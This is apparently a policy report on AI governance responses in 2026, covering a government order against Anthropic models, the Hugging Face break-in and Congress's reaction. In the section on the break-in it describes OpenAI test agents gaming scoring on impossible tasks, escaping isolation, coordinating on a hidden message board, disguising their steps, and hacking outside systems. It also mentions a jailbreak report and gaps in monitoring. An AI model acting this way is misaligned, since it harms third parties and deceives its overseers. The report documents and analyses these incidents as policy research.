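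The threat did not stop New York or Illinois, but it may have made the state laws more alike, since copying California weakened the complaint about fifty sets of rules. The federal law proposed in the order would also exempt state child-safety laws, which had identifiable victims behind them, but not state laws on catastrophic risk.

Congress had not passed a national AI standard by the end of June 2026. The same disagreement over federal and state power had blocked a data-security law after the Equifax breach.

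### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for every customer. It had released Fable widely that week. News reports said, nearly correctly, that a government order took the models off the market.

The document was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not published it. But a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Reuters also saw a copy. The fullest account is *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence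 before giving any foreign person access to the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not separate foreigners from everybody else at short notice, so it shut out Americans too.

A report of a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards, prompted the letter. Another company had told senior officials that researchers could use the jailbreak to reach the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the warning came from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reported that officials feared Chinese or Russian intelligence services would use the models. None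 of these accounts describes an actual attack.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic called it a narrow potential jailbreak that posed no more risk than other models already on sale. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Each side had an interest in its own version, and the government did not publish evidence that would settle the disagreement. Anthropic was also in a separate supply-chain dispute with the government that month, which may have made officials more likely to distrust the company.

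The order therefore followed a new capability and, at most, a near miss. The public learned of the danger from the government's action, whereas in the usual account of a focusing event, public alarm pushes the government to act. Congress had no part in the order. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation with developers before they released new models. The administration then moved to compulsion without any new law.

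The letter stretched existing law by relying on an export control act of 2018 and on rules about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considered it unprecedented to use those rules to restrict every foreigner in the world. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Italy's data protection authority had a clearer legal basis when it acted in 2023, because its law was plainly about personal data.

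Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to withdraw the order, arguing that it took the best models away from people who defend computer systems. On 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos again. The same day another developer said it was releasing its new models only to a small group of partners at first, at the government's request. By 1 July the government had agreed to lift the controls on both Anthropic models, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

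An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had meanwhile sued to have the order struck down, arguing that it exceeded the department's powers. Now that the controls are gone, a court may never decide that question, and the next administration official who wants a model switched off will not know whether the law allows it.

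## July to December 2026: the Hugging Face break-in and the response

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, announced that an AI system had broken into part of its network without a human directing it. Five days later OpenAI admitted that the attackers were its own agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. They had been taking an internal hacking test.

### What the agents did

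OpenAI runs such tests to find out how dangerous a model could be, so it had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. It had also tried to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another, but failed at both. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from a similar group, Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

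Many of these agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up; they looked for other ways to get a passing score. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but expected the program to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

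The motive matters because agents that expect a check on their methods have a reason to hide them. The investigators found that agents had disguised some of their steps, always on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the records examined. Other agents read the board, described the attack in their reasoning as unethical, and left.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records, which were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material before publication, but the investigators wrote that this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They did not study the later attack on OpenAI's own network by the agents under investigation, so the evidence for that attack comes from OpenAI.

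OpenAI's account of its own conduct is unflattering, which makes it easier to believe. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, security staff rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the agents' message board, but the people leading that response did not know the board existed. Testing resumed, and an agent soon built a new board. An alarm led staff to the agents on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitoring by studying this attack, so one would expect it to detect the same attack early.

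### Who was harmed and who could see it

The known harm was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. The company had found no tampering with its public models and was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. OpenAI later added that some agents had copied private test data into a public dataset and used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

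No injuries are known, and the losses were surely far too small to require OpenAI to report them under California's SB 53, though the disguised steps might have counted as deceiving the developer.

The break-in was a visible incident, since the public and lawmakers knew of it within days and OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. But nobody outside the companies could observe it directly, whereas members of Parliament in 1858 could smell the Thames by opening a window. A reporter for Fortune (2026) who read Hugging Face's 23-page account compared it to a strange science-fiction novel. Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey also pointed out in September that the public knows only about the incidents that companies disclose or victims discover.

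OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and one of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major one that might be the last. The term fits, because the incident showed that agents could escape control and attack strangers, and it did little damage. The term also suits OpenAI, because it makes a failure of supervision sound like a discovery about the technology. Supervision appears to have mattered a great deal. When OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, their tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test fell more than a hundredfold, according to the company's own figures.

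### The record to 6 December

As far as the public record shows, the break-in had produced no new law by 6 December 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | "Kill switch" bill in the US House | Proposal |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act in the US House | Proposal |
| By 10 September | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Binding law, from bills older than the break-in |
| 10 September | Senate investigation of OpenAI becomes public | Inquiry |
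| September | Senate talks on a bill by Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune | Proposal |
| 29 September | A campaign group sues OpenAI | Lawsuit |
| 30 September | Senate hearing on "rogue AI" | Inquiry |
| 16 October | *Politico* publishes Anthropic's draft bill | Proposal |
| 9 November | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Declaration |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Lawsuit |
| 23 November | UN Secretary-General asks for a global framework within a year | Declaration |
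| 30 November | Britain proposes a "Manchester Compact" | Proposal |

The two California laws are the nearest thing to an exception. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 requires it to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Both bills were introduced in early 2025. The break-in may have gained them a few late votes, but LaCasse does not connect it with either.

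OpenAI did change its practices. It paused part of its training, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and began to require monitoring in tests like the one that went wrong. These are the company's own decisions, so it can reverse them. That would be harder if OpenAI wrote them into the safety framework that California law requires it to follow.

### Two House bills in two days

Both House bills appeared two days after OpenAI's admission. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the first, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, with penalties of up to $2 million a day for failing to comply. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency, and a company that disobeyed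 would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a similar shutdown requirement.

The FRONTIER Act is broader and has a longer history. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026), in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, presents it as part of a larger plan called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call (2026) reported on a draft of that plan on 4 June, more than a month before the attack. The bill would let the government restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the developer could then demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify its order. Each violation would cost up to $10 million per day. Federal officials could restrict a model on those grounds only under this bill,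 which might discourage improvised orders like the one the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June.

Neither the kill switch nor the emergency order would have helped Hugging Face much. OpenAI could already stop its tests, and began doing so on 19 July when it learned what the agents were doing. The government could not have ordered a shutdown any earlier, because it did not know either. A ban on releasing dangerous models would not have applied, since OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack. The incident is a better argument for monitoring internal tests and for making companies report early signs of trouble. Supporters of the kill switch can fairly reply that in another incident the company might know what its agents were doing and be unable to stop them. Congress has also passed laws before that were a poor fit for the event that prompted them, as it did after thalidomide.

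The larger obstacle was the old dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to prevent catastrophic risks. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the Great American AI Act the best federal plan yet for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The break-in gave neither side a reason to give way, since supporters of a national law could cite it as proof that the matter was too serious for fifty legislatures, and supporters of state laws could cite it as proof that nobody should weaken the only rules in force. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan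 Caucus* (2026) still described AI bills, including ones on kill switches, as being in committee.

### September in the Senate

Senators became serious about a bill seven weeks after OpenAI's admission, and the immediate cause seems to have been the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. He left in early September, saying that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, wrote on 10 September that this had startled some lawmakers into paying attention. According to LaCasse, people close to the talks between Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar also said that the resignation was the main motive for their bill.

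The break-in probably made Coxon easier to believe. Members of Congress were away from Washington in August, when the detailed reports of the break-in came out, so they would have had trouble acting on it then. In a letter of 16 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking the Senate for binding standards. They cited both the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers. They also wanted the government to require independent checks on models before companies used them internally, which fits the break-in better than a kill switch does.

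OpenAI also asked for a law, announcing on 9 September that it was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Like the American drug industry in the 1930s, it may have been trying to shape a law it expected.

*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the senators were considering whether to require AI companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions. The draft would also override state laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus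 on 15 September, and President Trump still opposed regulation. His administration preferred a voluntary system for reviewing new models. It had described the system to a handful of companies in August but had not published the details.

The next day, Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*) judged that the chance to act before the November elections had almost gone. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the parties did not agree on the bill, so a committee could not take it up until after the election. The news site Punchbowl reported that disagreements with Anthropic had also put the deal on hold, according to Newsquawk (2026).

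The talks were progressing, but nineteen days later they had stalled. Parliament took eighteen days to pass the whole Act of 1858. Both groups of lawmakers faced a deadline, but it helped in London because ministers had arrived with a bill that already settled who would pay and who would decide, whereas the senators in Washington were still negotiating the text.

At the hearing on 30 September, senators discussed making developers pay for whatever damage their systems caused, a simpler idea than the stalled bill. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Hawley, who chaired the hearing, supported this. He had opened the investigation of OpenAI and sent the company 16 questions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to testify. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor who testified, thought that existing laws on negligence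 and defective products might already apply. But he told Tech Policy Press, which published Liu's report, that relying on them would produce a lot of confusing cases. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault, when an AI agent injures somebody or damages critical infrastructure. That rule would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in unless the company's platform counted as critical infrastructure.

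Other senators worried about China. Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027, though Trump can still veto legislation. Some House Democrats want a special committee on AI with the power to compel evidence, and three members, drawn from both parties, are starting a caucus on AI safety.

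### Lawsuits and a company's draft

The break-in led directly to two lawsuits. In one, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court on 29 September to forbid OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. The group relied on the state's law against unauthorised computer access and did not ask for money. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". The case may be hard to prove, because the statute punishes people who knowingly enter a computer without permission, and OpenAI's staff did not know what their agents were doing.

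California itself sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Los Angeles Times* reported the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The warnings in May and early July are likely to help the state's case. Both suits ask judges to apply laws that existed before July. A ruling would bind OpenAI and could show other developers what courts expect, but neither suit can create a general duty to monitor agents or report incidents.

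Quartz (2026) reported that in June Anthropic had publicly asked Congress to require independent tests and to let the government block or delay models that posed catastrophic risks. On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that the company had written and been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and evaluators would need no licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to change.

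Safety campaigners thought the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. If that bill was the FRONTIER Act, they had a good argument on emergency powers, because the act would let officials issue an order first and defend it afterwards. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted only a few days, so a government that had to persuade a judge first might still have been preparing its case when the attack ended. But a court hearing would have protected Anthropic from an order like the one it received in June.

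### International declarations

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limit on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The promise to share alerts is relevant to the break-in because Hugging Face had to work out for itself that it was under attack.

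On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot force governments to do so.

A week later the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will promote it when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham warned mainly about AI that improves itself without human direction, so it is hard to tell how much the break-in influenced the proposal. He indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary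 committee had asked for a bill in September. Slow G20 negotiations could therefore delay binding rules in Britain.

### Attention and opinion

The story stayed in the news longer than most stories about computer break-ins do. It was covered when Hugging Face and OpenAI made their first statements, from 16 to 21 July, and again when they published more details at the end of that month. It returned with the technical reports on 26 August, the Senate investigation on 10 September, and the hearing and the first lawsuit at the end of September. No gap between these dates was longer than four weeks. California sued 47 days after the hearing and 123 days after the first disclosure.

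These dates show how long institutions kept giving reporters news, not how much the public read. A count of articles or broadcast minutes would measure that better. Still, most of the later coverage depended on someone publishing a report, opening an inquiry or going to court.

Polls cannot show whether the break-in changed public opinion, because the available questions differ. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. 58 percent said not far enough, and 21 percent said too far. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 91 percent wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI, but gives no sample, dates or exact wording. People can favour "guardrails" without wanting any particular law, so that figure would probably have been high before July as well.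 The polls do suggest that Congress was not waiting for public support, since a majority already wanted more regulation two years before the break-in.

### The cryptography announcement of 5 December

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. The companies had told the American government first. They described no immediate threat to the public, and no attacker was known to have used the weaknesses, but Bitcoin's price still fell sharply. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, 2026) reports that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard banks use online.

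Officials had already acted. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to finish their own move in the first half of 2027.

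The agency could give this advice quickly because the replacement already existed. NIST, the American standards agency, had opened a public competition in 2016 for methods that could resist quantum computers, and published the first final standards in August 2024. Specialists spent those eight years attacking one another's proposals, a very thorough example of Kingdon's softening. The weaknesses do not affect these standards, so officials only had to change the date by which they wanted people to switch. After the break-in, lawmakers had no comparable standard for containing AI agents. They also had to decide who would set one and whether states could go further.

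This was administrative advice, and Congress passed no new law. The National Security Agency was doing its existing job of protecting government networks, and a private company that ignored the advice would face no new penalty. Such advice can also take a long time to work. In 2022 President Biden set 2035 as the target for moving federal systems to cryptography that resists quantum computers, and many organisations had barely begun.

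The advice would have been much less useful if the new standards had failed too. On 30 November Anthropic had published a separate attack, found by one of its models, on some problems in lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main new standards. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack did not break the standards. They expected it to improve, but still advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

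## Would a more harmful AI incident lead to binding rules?

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and had led to no new law by early December 2026. A more harmful incident might lead to one, and we can roughly judge the chances by comparing it with the Great Stink. Seven conditions held in London in the summer of 1858. Members of Parliament smelled the river themselves, and it stank for weeks. Everyone knew where the smell came from. Engineers had a remedy, and the Metropolitan Board of Works existed to build it. Ratepayers could pay for it instead of the Treasury, and no rival state could get ahead while London built its sewers.

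These conditions do not guarantee a law. The summer of 1857 met all seven to some degree, but the government poured lime into the river instead of legislating. The conditions are not all necessary either, since Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act although probably few of its members were near the oil. The list is more useful for identifying why it would be harder to pass a law after an AI incident than it was to pass one for sewers.

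In the table, "cyberattack" means an attack that people carry out with AI's help. "Loss of control" means AI agents doing something harmful that nobody told them to do, as they did in July.

| Condition | London, 1858 | Cyberattack | Death linked to a chatbot | Loss of control over agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers suffered themselves | Yes | Only if it hit services they use | Rarely, though many are parents | Not in July; possible in a larger case |
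| Harm lasted for weeks | Yes, about five | Sometimes | Yes for the family; lawsuits prolong the news | Depends on how soon somebody stops the agents |
| Plain source | Yes | Often not, as attackers hide | Chat records are plain, but their part in the death is open to dispute | Only if records survive and the developer shares them |
| Technical remedy | Yes | Partial: repairs and stronger safeguards | Partial: age limits and crisis referrals | Partial: isolation and monitoring |
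| Authority to carry it out | Yes, but a minister could block it | Security agencies, with little power over models | State attorneys general and courts | No American agency with that duty |
| Someone other than the Treasury could pay | Ratepayers | Developers or victims | Developers | Developers, as far as their money goes |
| No rival state would gain | Yes | No, if the rules slowed development | Mostly yes | No, if the rules slowed development |

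Deaths linked to chatbots are the closest parallel to the Great Stink, and they had led to state laws by 2025. It is hard to argue that requiring American chatbots to refer suicidal teenagers to a helpline would let China pull ahead in AI.

A loss of control is the least favourable case for binding rules, mainly because nobody has a dependable way to prevent one. But a law does not need to provide a complete remedy. The American drug law of 1938 required companies to test new medicines for safety before selling them, and lawmakers could similarly require developers to monitor their AI agents. Payment is less favourable to rules than it looks in the table. London's ratepayers got a cleaner river for their threepence, but developers would pay largely for other people's safety, and they are much better at lobbying than the ratepayers were.

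### The case for expecting a law

The July incident did little damage but drew a quick reaction. The sponsors of the "kill switch" bill explicitly cited it two days after OpenAI's admission, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive to ask for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general wrote to tell the company to preserve its records. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay published that month, describes both letters. The attorneys general's letter is more surprising, since a Republican president opposed regulation.

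Congress would also already have bills to work from if a larger incident occurred. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, though none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Warnings may also have a cumulative effect. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, said in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) that the break-in might not prompt regulation by itself. But it came only months after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed American officials with its ability to find software flaws.

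A more harmful incident would be more likely to lead to binding rules, mainly because it would have victims outside the industry. Hugging Face is an AI company, and its customers barely noticed the attack. If agents shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, their families could sue, testify and campaign, as Megan Garcia did after her son's death. If the cause was clear, at least one American state would probably pass a binding law within a year or so. Congress is harder to predict because the dispute over state laws would remain.

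### How people might explain it away

Campaigners had argued about this before July. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025), who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, criticises people who expect to win the argument once a small disaster happens. Elmore imagines an AI system killing thousands of intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has stopped following the story. Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know that it would confirm the danger, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next.

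One reader replied with an older comment by the writer Gwern, who thinks that calling an incident a "warning shot" is a matter of interpretation. Nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so anyone who wants to can call it an "easily patched minor bug". Gwern's example was Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened its users in 2023 and became a joke because it could not carry out its threats. Each such failure that does no harm makes the next seem less alarming.

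Other replies were more hopeful about shocks. Stefan Torges pointed to political science research that gives them a real part in policy change, and to the burst of activity after ChatGPT, though he thought most of it had not lasted. Owen Cotton-Barratt agreed with much of the essay but thought it attacked a weak version of the idea, since few people who study policy believe that a disaster is enough by itself to change it. A reader called dsj thought accidents help engineers more than campaigners, because investigators can study a real failure in detail, as they do after a plane crash. That benefit does not depend on public alarm, but it does require giving investigators access.

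The July incident was a fair test of Elmore's prediction, which proved partly right. She was wrong to expect confusion about the cause in this case, since OpenAI admitted responsibility within five days, but people did disagree about what the incident meant. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collected replies from social media users who called it a marketing stunt or said there was nothing to worry about because software has no intentions. These replies came from a columnist's critics, so they aren't a representative sample of the public. Lawfare published a better version of the marketing complaint, which accepts that the breach was real but argues that OpenAI used it to advertise its models' power.

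Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. The theft did far more damage than the July break-in, but *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes it as "wildly under-reported". The essay suggests that the July break-in got attention partly because the AI companies said it mattered. That may be right, but the Mexican case was also easier to blame on human misuse, because it involved an ordinary criminal and hacking was already illegal.

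If companies' announcements matter that much, companies have some control over which incidents the public learns about. State reporting rules arguably did not cover the July incident, as LawAI also concludes in a legal commentary. A company that expects disclosure to lead to binding rules has a reason to disclose less next time.

Observers can also blame a single firm. Jake Williams, a security researcher, told Kahn and Forlini that he suspected a failure of controls in OpenAI's laboratory. Blaming OpenAI alone became harder to defend when Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems, and Meta disclosed another case. But blaming one company need not prevent a general law. Only Massengill sold the poisonous elixir, yet the 1938 Act applied to every drug manufacturer.

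Supporters of regulation should worry most that an incident may lead people to ask for faster development or fewer restrictions. Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese model because American ones refused to examine the attack, as examining it looked too much like preparing one. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open tools for security. Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort, but the defenders' complaint was real. After a much larger attack, lawmakers could easily pay for better defences without regulating the developers of the attacking model.

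### Why a shared disaster may not slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect little from warning shots. It models a race between two players, which could be countries or companies, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. The player that deploys AGI first is the leader, and the other is the follower.

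| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | Value of a working AGI | $100 billion |
| *π* | Probability that the AGI is safe | 0.8 |
| *D* | Loss to each player if it is not | $1,000 billion |
| *I* | Leader's investment | $10 billion |
| *S* | Follower's share of the value | 0 |

The leader can expect to receive

(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

and the follower

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

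The term (1 − *π*)*D* is the expected loss from a disaster. It is the same in both lines because the disaster hurts the follower as much as the leader. A player has no preference between leading and following when the two amounts are equal. Setting them equal and removing the common term leaves

(1 − 2*S*)*πV* = *I*, or *V* = *I* ÷ [(1 − 2*S*)*π*].

A player prefers to lead when AGI is worth more than this amount. *D* no longer appears in the condition, so the severity of the disaster does not affect the choice.

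In the example, the threshold is $12.5 billion. If AGI is worth $100 billion, the leader expects to lose $130 billion and the follower $200 billion, so each player would rather lead. Leading is profitable only if AGI is worth more than $262.5 billion. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If *D* doubles, the upper threshold rises to $512.5 billion and the lower one stays the same, so players deploy at an expected loss over a wider range of values. Nuclear deterrence works differently in the model because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the cost of war counts against striking instead of canceling out.

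The algebra is correct, but it compares leading only with following. If neither player deploys, neither loses anything, which is better than losing $130 billion. Suppose a player that holds back thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival will deploy anyway. With *S* at zero, deploying is then the better choice only if

*πV* − *I* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *π*)*D*.

*D* disappears only when the rival is certain to deploy (*q* = 1). In the example, a player deploys if it thinks *q* is above 65 percent. If a warning shot doubles *D*, that threshold rises to 82.5 percent. A player that thought its rival was 75 percent likely to deploy would have deployed before the warning but would hold back after it.

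A 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, found that restraint by both sides can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the study models the time before a race begins, and that each side now takes the other's acceleration for granted. That may describe 2026 well, but it is an assumption about rivals' beliefs, which an incident could change. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that a careful lab that paused alone would only drop out of the race and lose its influence. It calls for labs to say publicly that they would slow down if their competitors did. In the model, a believable promise of that kind lowers *q*.

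The result also depends on both players being equally safe. If one thinks it is safer than its rival, *D* returns to the calculation as a reason to hurry. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", which equals *D* times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. In the example, a player that puts its own probability of safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7 gains $100 billion from the premium, enough to make it want to lead even if AGI is worth nothing. A warning shot that raises *D* would speed this player up. But if the incident happens in its own laboratory, the player may decide that its rival is safer, and it would then have a reason to hold back.

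Equal losses are a reasonable assumption for human extinction but a poor one for a smaller incident. Most warning shots would involve some losses that fall only on the company responsible, and those do not cancel out. OpenAI's competitors, for example, did not have to defend OpenAI against California's lawsuit. The assumption that the winner takes nearly everything also matters, because neither player would have a reason to rush if the follower got half the value.

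Tan's model covers the incentives of whoever deploys AGI and does not include a legislature. Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs, either by making the leader liable for an unsafe system or by making it share its winnings. Aligning the decision with both players' interests would require extra liability of twice *D*, or $2 trillion in the example, and Tan admits that no developer could put up that much. But a liability of only $100 billion would triple the threshold for leading, from $12.5 billion to $37.5 billion. Sharing the prize would require giving the follower about 49 percent of it. The model therefore supports passing a law after an incident more than it supports expecting the incident alone to change developers' behaviour.

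### International agreement

Congress can change the incentives for American companies but not for Chinese ones. The argument about China is therefore much stronger against rules that would stop or delay a release than against rules on reporting, audits or liability for damage, which need not slow a developer much. A state or country can pass these lighter rules on its own, as California did.

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks in November, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that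 the summit produced no formal agreement on AI.

The channel was still vague two months later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In Shenzhen that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side explained how this would work.

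The Chernobyl disaster is the most encouraging precedent. The Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and by the end of September governments had adopted two binding conventions. One required countries to warn of nuclear accidents that might affect their neighbours, and the other covered emergency help. The fallout had crossed borders, and its source was beyond dispute. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, included both the Soviet Union and the United States, and could draft the texts. But neither convention limited what reactors anyone could build.

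A serious AI incident that crossed borders could plausibly lead to a similar duty to give warning. Such a duty would require little of governments, and the two most important governments have already accepted the idea. An agreement to limit AI development would be much harder, because each country would want proof that the other was complying, and AI has no established inspectorate like the one for nuclear material. Tan expects such checks to calm a race while both sides are far from AGI. Near the end, they could have the opposite effect, because a country that saw it was about to lose might rush to deploy an unsafe system.

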